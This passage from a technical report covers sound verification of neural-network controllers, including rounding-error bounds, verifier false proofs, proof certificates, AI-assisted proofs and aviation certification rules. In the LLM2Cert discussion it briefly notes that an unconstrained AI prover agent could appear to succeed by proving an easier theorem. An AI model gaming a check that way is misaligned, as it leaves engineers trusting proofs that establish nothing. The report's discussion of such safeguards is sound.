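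Many of the false alarms came from the mathematical library. CBMC usually treated a call to a function such as the exponential as if it could return any number, so it reported violations that the real code never produces. When the researchers supplied C code for the library functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, while its correct ones fell only from 371 to 354. But with the same code, PeSCo classified 27 faulty programs as safe, up from 10.

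Network size is another obstacle. The benchmark includes 296 properties of ReLU networks trained for control tasks, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC decided 80 of them correctly, and the other tools decided none. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version got 231 of the 912 programs right and ten wrong, while its 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong.

These tools are therefore not yet practical for verifying a controller with 96 tanh neurons. A more promising method is to prove an error bound for each small function and include those bounds in a proof about the exact network.

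### Proving a bound on the exponential

Most implementations of tanh, sigmoid and SiLU depend on the exponential. A typical proof of its accuracy has four steps:

1. **Reduce the input.** Write $x=k\ln2+r$, where $k$ is a whole number and $|r|\le0.347$. Then $e^x=2^ke^r$, and multiplying by $2^k$ is exact unless the result leaves the normal range of the format. Computing $r$ does involve rounding, so careful libraries store $\ln2$ in two parts to keep that error small.
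2. **Replace $e^r$ with a polynomial $p(r)$.** Sollya, a tool for designing such functions, searches for coefficients that the computer can store exactly and bounds the largest error. A Taylor polynomial of degree 6 has a relative error of up to 0.00000016 here. The best polynomial of that degree reduces it to about 0.000000002.
3. **Bound the rounding.** Gappa, another tool, tracks the range and error of every intermediate result and produces a proof that a proof checker can verify.
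4. **Add the two errors.** If $\hat p(r)$ is the value that the computer actually obtains for the polynomial, then

$$|\hat p(r)-e^r|\;\le\;\underbrace{|\hat p(r)-p(r)|}_{\text{rounding}}+\underbrace{|p(r)-e^r|}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

CoqInterval can prove the approximation bound inside the proof assistant Coq, by enclosing $p(r)-e^r$ over the whole interval.

In a direct 32-bit evaluation, rounding contributes a relative error of roughly $2u$, or 0.00000012. This is about sixty times the error of the best polynomial, so a higher-degree polynomial would barely reduce the total error. Many libraries instead evaluate the polynomial in 64-bit arithmetic and round once at the end, which brings the total error close to $u$.

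A correctly rounded function always returns the 32-bit number nearest to the exact value, so all correctly rounded libraries give identical results. Rounding also preserves order, so a correctly rounded function never decreases in code if it never decreases in exact arithmetic. Correct rounding can't prevent the jumps in slope or the loss of inverses.

CORE-MATH provides correctly rounded versions of tanh, the exponential and the error function, among others, using algorithms that researchers have formally verified. RLIBM instead computes the correct 32-bit result for each input and the interval of real numbers that round to it. It then uses linear programming to find a polynomial whose value falls within the interval for every input. The polynomial only has to be close enough to the exact function to round correctly, not as close as possible.

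Many programs use libraries without this guarantee. The developers of MUSL, for example, say only that most of its functions should have small errors. The international floating-point standard requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic, but the 1999 C standard leaves even the accuracy of addition to each implementation. The 2023 C standard is meant to bring C and the floating-point standard closer together.

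For a 32-bit function of one variable, exhaustive testing can replace the proof, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* compares several libraries, and the worst errors it lists for such functions are upper bounds. In 64-bit arithmetic, nobody can test every input, so the listed errors are only lower bounds on the worst error. An exhaustive test covers only the library version and processor that the engineers used.

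### Lookup tables and fixed-point arithmetic

Small processors often look up tanh in a table, as in the pendulum controller of Hose and colleagues. Many also use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers multiplied by a fixed scale, such as $1/4096$.

Consider a table of tanh with entries every $1/64$ from 0 to 8, which makes 513 entries. The program rounds each input to a multiple of $1/4096$, draws a straight line between the two nearest entries and reverses the sign for negative inputs. The entries and results are multiples of $1/16384$. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.770 in size, so the error of the straight line is at most

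$$\frac{0.770}{8}\left(\frac1{64}\right)^2\approx0.000023.$$

| Source of error | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Rounding the input | 0.000122 |
| Straight line between entries | 0.000023 |
| Rounding the entries | 0.000031 |
| Rounding the result | 0.000031 |
| Total | 0.000207 |

More than half of the total error comes from rounding the input, so adding more table entries would reduce it only a little. The table's range also matters. If the table stopped at 4 and the program returned 1 for larger inputs, the error for those inputs would reach 0.00067.

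A 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, so engineers can check this table against a high-precision tanh almost instantly. They must also check what happens to numbers outside the range 16 bits can represent, which with these settings is −8 to just below 8. If the program doesn't limit larger values, 8.5 wraps around to −7.5, and the computed tanh is about −1 instead of about 1. A proof must therefore show either that every pre-activation stays in range or that the processor holds out-of-range values at the nearest limit.

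Fixed-point arithmetic represents numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, so sums are exact if nothing overflows, and the order of addition doesn't matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests it for obtaining proofs that hold for the deployed network. The weights must be rounded to whole multiples of some unit too, but this adds no error if the proof is about the network with the rounded weights.

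### Quantised splines

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. *KANtize* applies it to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and replaces each B-spline calculation with a table. In most of the networks tested, the B-spline values could drop to three bits with little loss of accuracy, while the learned coefficients needed about five. On graphics processors, 8-bit tables made the networks 2.1 to 2.9 times faster.

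These results describe average accuracy on test data, and an average can hide large errors in individual curves. Halfway between two knots, the four nonzero cubic B-splines equal 1/48, 23/48, 23/48 and 1/48, which add up to 1. If the three-bit levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, these values round to 0, 3/7, 3/7 and 0, which add up to 6/7. A spline whose coefficients all equal 5 should equal 5 everywhere, but the quantised version gives about 4.29 at that point.

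Once its B-spline values are quantised, a spline can fall outside the range between its smallest and largest coefficients, so a verifier has to widen that range by the quantisation error. With eight bits, each B-spline value is wrong by at most 0.002, so a curve with coefficients between -1 and 1 is wrong by at most 0.008. With three bits, the curve is wrong by at most 0.29.

### The same network on different machines

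Engineers usually train a network on graphics processors and run it on a much smaller device. The two machines may give different outputs even with identical weights. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction of the two large numbers comes first. In 64-bit arithmetic, it equals 1 either way. *TAO* (2025) lists three common causes of these differences: changes in the order of sums, software that merges several operations into one, and variation in how a processor schedules its work.

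Compilers can make similar changes. With "fast maths" settings, a compiler may reorder sums. It may also assume that NaN never occurs, which can remove a check that an engineer added to catch it. Some software also replaces very small numbers with zero.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász and two colleagues deliberately built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their behaviour when the precision or the order of operations changes. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Most of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but that only makes their proofs correct for the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

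The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified tool that calculates in exact fractions and proves that small changes to an image can't alter its classification. Murray found false proofs for three ordinary ReLU networks, but only for changes of 0.000002 or less. Murray also searched for false proofs at the usual sizes of change, which are at least tens of thousands of times larger, and found none.

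Murray then added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. But 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the original outputs. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. Neither the accuracy nor the proof in exact arithmetic revealed the problem, so a certifier needs an explicit bound on the rounding error.

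### Adding the error to the network proof

*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) describes an implemented activation function as the exact one multiplied by $1+\delta$, with $|\delta|\le\ell u$. The constant $\ell$ depends on the function and the platform, and is 6 for the safe tanh above.

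Murray's method carries a bound on the total error from layer to layer. It covers ReLU and other functions that need no rounding, and Murray expects that functions such as tanh would add one more term. For tanh, with its slope of at most 1, a simple version of the rule is

$$D_k=S\,D_{k-1}+(n+1)\,u\,(S+b)+e_\varphi.$$

$D_k$ bounds the error in any output of layer $k$, and $n$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. $S$ is the largest sum of absolute weights into one neuron, $b$ is the largest absolute bias, and $e_\varphi$ is the error of the implemented tanh. The first term bounds the error carried forward from earlier layers, and the second bounds the rounding error in the weighted sum. A full proof would also include much smaller terms in $u^2$.

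For example, a controller might have three hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, inputs between −1 and 1, and an output layer with no activation function. We assume that $S=4$ and $b=1$, and use $n=32$ for every layer.

| Layer | Error bound |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0.00001 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.00005 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.00021 |
| Output | 0.00087 |

If the command must not exceed 0.5, it is enough to prove that the exact network never exceeds 0.499. Only about 0.00003 of the error comes from tanh and the rest comes from the weighted sums, so a more accurate tanh library would hardly change the result. The bound holds for any order of addition, which is one of the main differences between machines.

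The choice of arithmetic affects the error much more. The error would be about two trillionths in 64-bit arithmetic and about 7 in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is far too large for a useful proof. Murray's tool likewise certified nothing in the 16-bit format. With the fixed-point table above and exact sums, the error would be about 0.017, nearly all of it from the table and the rounding of its inputs.

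The error bound roughly quadruples with each layer in this example. *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth. This method therefore suits shallow controllers better than large image networks.

An alternative is to widen the bounds on each activation function. The two lines that enclose tanh between −1 and 2 stay at least about 0.00003 from the curve, so they already enclose the safe 32-bit version. The verifier still has to allow for rounding in the weighted sums. In a closed loop, the remaining command error acts as a small disturbance at every step, and the reachability proof has to include it.

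Accounting for rounding can make some proofs fail. It lowered the share of images that Murray could certify from 95.7% to 95.5% for a network that classifies handwritten digits, and from 46.1% to 18.9% for one that classifies colour photographs. Tighter bounds from 64-bit test runs raised the latter figure to 33.0%. A network with the same design as the photograph classifier, but trained on handwritten characters, lost only about one percentage point. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the changes that the proof must cover.

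Aircraft manufacturers already analyse rounding in conventional control software. Urban and Miné report that manufacturers use Fluctuat to assess the accuracy of floating-point calculations in C libraries, and Astrée to rule out overflows and other run-time errors in programs of up to a few million lines. Both tools analyse the C source, so their results apply to the program on the aircraft only if the compiler has translated it correctly.

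## Why should anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier can report a false proof if its mathematics or code contains a mistake. The faulty tangent rule for tanh that Vertovec and colleagues printed is a mathematical mistake. Mistakes in the code are harder to notice. When a verifier reports a violation, it also gives an input that anyone can test, but it usually gives nothing to check when it reports a proof.

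### Errors on record

In VNN-COMP, a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. These counts of wrong answers in the main track come from Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
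| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |

These numbers are higher than the number of false proofs because they also count reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox reports a proof when a numerical search finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is unsound.

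The two columns for 2025 differ because of rounding. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, once counting only exact violations and once also counting near misses of up to 0.000001. Under the second rule, 433 more answers counted as wrong, all of them proofs accepted under the exact rule. A property that holds by less than a millionth is still true, so these 433 answers don't show that any verifier was wrong. In 2026, only an exact violation could count against another tool's proof.

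Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. In response, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly, so any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 cases is wrong. Strong attack programs, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find these inputs.

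α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs with one of their settings. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, including one for each of the ten cases for one tanh network. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, although neither could read the two transformer networks. A tool can also pass this test by returning "unknown".

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both computed their bounds with a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling. This operation slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library silently bounded the wrong function. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspect that its tanh errors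 involve the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the specific cause remains unknown.

### Proving the mathematics

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a written proof with a small core, called the kernel. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function*, used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that sigmoid always increases, approaches 0 and 1 at its two ends, and has derivatives of every order. They also proved a formula for those derivatives:

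$$\sigma^{(n)}=\sum_{j=0}^{n}(-1)^j\,j!\;S(n+1,\,j+1)\;\sigma^{\,j+1},$$

where $S(m,r)$ counts the ways to divide $m$ objects into $r$ non-empty groups.

This formula supports two of the bounding methods described earlier. For $n=2$ it gives

$$\sigma''=\sigma(1-\sigma)(1-2\sigma),$$

which is positive when $\sigma<\tfrac12$ and negative when $\sigma>\tfrac12$. Sigmoid is therefore convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, as the tangent and secant rules assume. Taylor models need a limit on the size of a derivative. Every derivative of sigmoid is a polynomial in $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the limit follows from bounding a polynomial on that interval. For $\sigma''$ it is about 0.0963.

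The paper's main theorem, a version of the universal approximation theorem, is that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval to within any chosen positive error, everywhere on the interval. The proof constructs the network as a staircase. Each neuron supplies one steep step, and its output weight is the change in the function from one grid point to the next. The proof is about 1,350 lines long, and two-thirds of those lines bound the error in special cases. In a worked example, this construction needs about 6,900 neurons with weights of about 61,000 to approximate a wavy function to within 0.01.

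The theorem is of very little use to a certifier because it establishes that a suitable network exists, but the certifier needs to know how a particular trained network behaves. It also covers only functions of one input and uses exact real numbers. Bryant and colleagues did not verify any bounding lines or verifier. The facts about sigmoid are more useful because someone could use them to build verified bounds. They would extend to tanh through the identity $\tanh(x)=2\sigma(2x)-1$, but GELU would need separate work.

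### A certificate for a tiny network

Another remedy is to leave the verifier unproved but have it write a proof of each answer, called a certificate, which a much simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving verifiers correct is usually intractable because they are complex and optimised for speed, but with certificates only the checker needs to be correct.

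Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Their example is a network with two ReLU neurons,

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\bigr), \qquad 2\le x_1\le3,\quad -1\le x_2\le1,$$

whose output must never lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the inputs of the two neurons and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their outputs. The network's equations are

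$$b_1=x_1-x_2,\qquad b_2=-2f_1,\qquad y=f_2.$$

The certificate assumes that a violation exists, so that $y\ge0.25$, and derives a contradiction in every case:

- **Neuron 1 is off.** Then $b_1\le0$. But the first equation gives $b_1\ge2-1=1$.
- **Neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off.** Then $f_2=0$. But $f_2=y\ge0.25$.
- **Both neurons are on.** Then $f_1=b_1$, $f_2=b_2$ and $b_2\ge0$. The certificate supplies the weights −2, 1 and −2 for these three equations:

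$$x_1-x_2-b_1=0,\qquad -b_2-2f_1=0,\qquad b_1-f_1=0.$$

Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives $b_2=-2x_1+2x_2$. The right-hand side is at most $-4+2=-2$, which contradicts $b_2\ge0$.

The checker has to confirm that the equations match the network, that the cases cover every possibility, and that the weighted sums produce the stated contradictions, but it doesn't have to search for the weights used in those sums. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

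On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, producing certificates added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and almost all attempts succeeded. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But certificates for larger problems can be enormous, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations to produce certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that reduces certificate size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%.

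The checker can also be wrong. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proves the mathematics the checker relies on, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

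### Do certificates cover smooth functions?

Isac and colleagues produce certificates that cover ReLU and can extend to other piecewise-linear functions. They left sigmoid and tanh for future work because these functions can't be divided into finitely many linear cases.

A certificate for a smooth function could use bounding lines instead. For the earlier example with two tanh neurons, the certificate would list the lower line $0.582z-0.200$ for each neuron, and the checker would add the two lines, which is as easy as the arithmetic in the ReLU example. Confirming that tanh stays above the line between −1 and 2 is harder, because the checker needs guaranteed bounds on tanh itself.

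*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It defines neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean and checks certificates from outside verifiers against those definitions. Its format for α,β-CROWN certificates records an interval and bounding lines for each neuron, but the adjustable parts the paper describes are for ReLU. For rigorous bounds on functions such as the exponential, it relies on Arb/FLINT, outside software whose results Lean's kernel does not check. So neither format gives a complete, independently checked proof for a tanh controller. CoqInterval, described in the previous section, already proves rigorous bounds on such functions, so the missing step looks achievable.

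Checking also reduces what a verifier can prove. On 30 problems with handwritten digits, bounds computed in Lean proved six, while an unchecked version of α-CROWN reported 13. Even those six depend on an assumption, because the bounds use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't reason about. George and colleagues built an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, but it is slow. One stage of a search for counterexamples to a controller's stability took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

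Competitions do not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

### Qualifying a tool under DO-330

Aviation has its own procedure for deciding whether to trust a tool. Engineers must qualify a tool if its output replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies that output. DO-330, a standard published in 2011, lists what they must show at each of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets the level from the kind of harm the tool could do and the design assurance level of the software:

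| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other activities | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that converts a trained network into flight code could insert an error, so for a level A controller it must be qualified to TQL-1, which is about as demanding as level A. A verifier doesn't change the flight code, so it needs only TQL-5 if engineers rely on it just for the property it checks, or TQL-4 if they also use its result to skip other work, such as some tests.

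At TQL-5, engineers mainly have to show that the tool does what they need in the setting where they use it. At TQL-4, they also need evidence from the tool's development, including its detailed requirements. That evidence would be hard to assemble for α,β-CROWN, which runs on PyTorch and graphics processors and needs Gurobi for some problems. New versions appear every year, and each would need another assessment.

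If a qualified checker confirms every certificate, the solver's output is verified, so the solver itself needs no qualification. The checker is a small program that does arithmetic and compares numbers, and it can stay the same when the solver changes. Using it should save the most qualification work at TQL-4 and less at TQL-5, which requires little evidence about a tool's internals, although engineers would still have to test for false proofs like those Zhou and colleagues found. These savings are inferred from the rules, not measured.

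### Precedents in avionics

Urban and Miné describe several formal tools that aircraft software developers use or are considering. Of these, CompCert, a C compiler, is the closest precedent for a proved tool. Under DO-178C, verifying source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if the compilation is also assured. CompCert's developers used Coq to prove that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, provided that the source avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The static analyser Astrée can establish that the source avoids them. The proof took a massive effort, but engineers who use the compiler don't have to repeat it.

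Testing supports the value of CompCert's proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah compiled randomly generated C programs and found more than 325 bugs in compilers including GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, they found errors only in parts the proof did not cover.

CompCert is also a precedent for certificates. An unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker accepts or rejects each result. A neural network solver with a separate checker works the same way.

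Static analysers show that a tool can be useful in certification without a machine-checked proof of its own code. Astrée and aiT, a tool that computes an upper limit on a program's running time, are both based on a general theory of sound approximation. Their developers didn't prove the tools' code correct in a proof assistant, so users rely on testing and qualification. A neural network verifier could be trusted on the same basis, but most are research software, whereas Astrée analyses ordinary C code and has a long industrial record.

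### Proofs written by AI

CompCert's proof took several person-years, which few projects can spare, but AI systems are now reducing the work required. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code produced about 6,000 lines of proof in Rocq, the new name for Coq. The proof shows that a compiler stage preserves the meaning of every program that terminates. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the work, but wrote none of the proof directly.

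Two papers from October 2026 apply AI provers to numerical code and controllers. One, *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, covers AI-written programs for graphics processors. A small conventional compiler translates each program into Lean, an automatic solver handles the easier steps, and an AI agent attempts the rest. The proofs use 32-bit arithmetic instead of exact real numbers, but the compiler can translate only some programs.

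*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses an AI agent to prove in Lean that a proposed certificate for a controller meets the required conditions. The software fixes the theorem, the controller and the certificate in advance, and does not let the agent add assumptions or leave gaps in the proof. Without these restrictions, an agent could appear to succeed by proving an easier theorem.

Lean can check the proof, but not whether the theorem is the one the engineers need. If a rudder limit should be 30 degrees and the theorem has 30 radians, a flawless proof would be useless. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which reports using Claude Opus 5.5 for part of a proof about a different kind of software, identifies checking the theorem statement as the human reviewer's remaining task. AI therefore reduces the work of writing proofs much more than the work of reviewing requirements, modelling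 the aircraft or patient, and qualifying the checker.

AI also makes verifiers easier to write. The AI-written Vibecheck had no recorded wrong answers in the 2026 competition. That is encouraging, but a hidden error like the one in auto_LiRPA could go undetected in such a test. If Vibecheck produced certificates, a certifier could rely on its proofs without reviewing its code. For smooth networks, the checker would also need proofs that the bounding lines enclose tanh, GELU or a learned spline. These proofs are short and follow a pattern, so they are a promising task for an AI prover.

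## What evidence do the rules for flight software ask for?

A proof helps an applicant only if it meets an objective that the authority recognises. For conventional airborne software, most objectives come from DO-178C, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at design assurance level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. It dates from 2011 and assumes that people write the software's logic.

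### Requirements, traceability and coverage

Under DO-178C, engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do. At levels A to C, they refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from before writing the code. Traceability links these stages. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This helps them find code that may do something nobody asked for and required functions that are missing.

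The engineers then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests execute, which is called structural coverage. For example, suppose this line controls the spoilers on an aircraft's wings:

```c
if (on_ground && speed > 60) deploy = 1;
```

| Level | Coverage required | Tests needed for this line |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement runs | One, with both conditions true |
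| B | Every decision also comes out both true and false | Two |
| A | Each condition also changes the outcome by itself | Three: both true, then each one false in turn |
| D | None | None |

If code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Suppose a programmer left in a line that centres the rudder at one altitude. No requirement mentions that altitude, so the tests would probably never execute the line, and the coverage report would show that it hadn't run.

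### One test covers the whole network

The network with two tanh neurons from the introduction takes three lines of C:

```c
float z1 = 2000.0f * x - 1008.0f;
float z2 = 2000.0f * x - 1012.0f;
return 0.5f * safe_tanh(z1) - 0.5f * safe_tanh(z2);
```

Neither this code nor `safe_tanh` contains an if-statement, so there are no decisions to cover. Leaving aside the library's exponential function, a single test at $x=0$ executes every line and gives 100% coverage, even by the level A measure. The test returns 0 and misses the spike near $x=0.505$, where the output exceeds its limit. The spike comes from the values of the weights and biases, not from any single line of code.

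Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, make the same point about neural networks in general: every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. The choice of activation function makes only a small difference to the number of tests needed. If the program computes ReLU with an if-statement inside a loop, one test covers both outcomes as long as one neuron is on and another is off. A spline written as a chain of if-statements needs an input in every piece, but a spline that looks up its piece by index may need only one test.

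Neural networks also lack traceability. The spacecraft controllers of Holt and his colleagues contain about 2,500 trained parameters, and nobody could trace any one of them to a specific requirement.

Level D largely avoids both problems because it requires tests against the high-level requirements but not evidence about the code's internal structure. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine learning system can meet the level D objectives. Cofer describes level D software as a black box and suggests a few additions for a network, such as its training data, operating conditions and basic architecture. His example of an architecture is a three-layer network with tanh activation functions. At level D, the activation function might therefore only be mentioned in a description, without a proof.

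### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. It requires a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, so a network's documents would have to state which version of GELU the software uses. The method must also be sound, and engineers must justify that claim. A proven bounding line can meet this condition, but the spline errors that Schwartz and colleagues measured only at sample points do not. Engineers must also justify every assumption in the analysis, such as the range of each input.

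The proof has to apply to the program that runs on the aircraft, so it must account for compilation and rounding. Engineers must always run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about the software cannot show that it works with the hardware.

Structural coverage measures tests, so DO-333 asks for other evidence where proofs replace them. Engineers must show that:

- the analysis fully covers each requirement
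- the set of requirements is complete
- the code has no unintended flows of data
- the code contains nothing extraneous.

Completeness is the hardest of these for a network. The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output. "The rudder command never exceeds 30 degrees" is a useful property, but a network that always commands 30 degrees would satisfy it. Even a long list of such properties can allow unintended behaviour.

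### EASA's objectives

EASA chose to develop guidance before approving the first applications. Its main document so far is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply those objectives to an individual certification project. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with people.

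The central idea is learning assurance: planned activities that show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe these objectives, among others:

| Objective | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Requirements for data quality, and checks against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Performance measures, and results on independent data |
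| LM-03 | Identification of the training tools, and their qualification if the applicant claims credit for them |
| LM-04 | Quantifiable limits on the error for new inputs |
| LM-06 | Evidence that converting the trained network for flight does not degrade its behaviour |

LM-06 would apply if engineers replaced tanh with a lookup table or one version of GELU with another. Halilovic and his colleagues made a similar change when they smoothed each ReLU after training. In 2020, AVSI, an aerospace research organisation, published a list of open certification questions that included how much retraining a change to an activation function would require. A proved bound on the change in the network's output could help answer that question.

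EASA also expects evidence of generalisation, stability and robustness, which Cofer defines by where the input lies. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training examples, stability concerns small disturbances around those examples, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the permitted operating conditions. Research papers often use "robustness" for what Cofer calls stability.

Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes stability as a formal property. Let $X$ be an input and $\Omega$ a box around it that allows each measurement to change by 5% of its value. Output $i$ must stay between $l_i(X)$ and $u_i(X)$, so the verifier has to prove that

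$$\max_{Z\in\Omega}\;\max_i\;\max\bigl(f_i(Z)-u_i(X),\;l_i(X)-f_i(Z)\bigr)\le0.$$

The two-input network from earlier sections, $\tanh(x_1+x_2)+\tanh(x_1-x_2)$, gives 0.816 at $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$. If each input can change by 5%, plain interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0.748 and 0.882. This proves stability if the output is permitted to change by 0.1 in either direction. However, a percentage tolerance allows no change in an input that equals zero. A requirement for a controller whose inputs measure distance from a target would therefore need an absolute tolerance as well.

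### ForMuLA

In April 2023, EASA published ForMuLA, a report on formal methods for learning assurance written with the avionics company Collins Aerospace. According to EASA's summary, ForMuLA concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in the concept paper.

The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Cofer reports that the work included monotonicity, which might mean, for example, that a rise in a damage signal never increases the estimated life. Statistical methods addressed data quality.

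This is encouraging but limited support for flight controllers. The estimates guide maintenance on the ground, so a person can question a strange result before anyone acts on it. Unlike a controller, the bearing network also doesn't affect its own next measurement. The report recommends no particular method or tool, and EASA acknowledges that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. EASA planned to use the report in MLEAP, a research project it launched in May 2022. According to EASA, the test cases for MLEAP included drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

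### From guidance to rules

EASA proposed its first AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper. Avionics and Testing Innovations reports in *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* that the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no answers.

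The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA lists only the proposed version. Applicants can therefore see what objectives EASA is considering for reinforcement learning, but they can't yet rely on them as settled.

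### The joint standard, ED-324

Europe and the United States hope to share one technical standard, as they do with DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. The standard treats the network and the data processing around it as a single unit, and calls for evidence about its requirements, data, training and verification. DO-178C still governs the final software.

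Bezzecchi and colleagues draw attention to the step between the trained model and that software. Engineers can't confirm that the two match by checking each software item separately, so they must also compare the integrated implementation with the trained model. The rounding bounds described earlier apply to this comparison.

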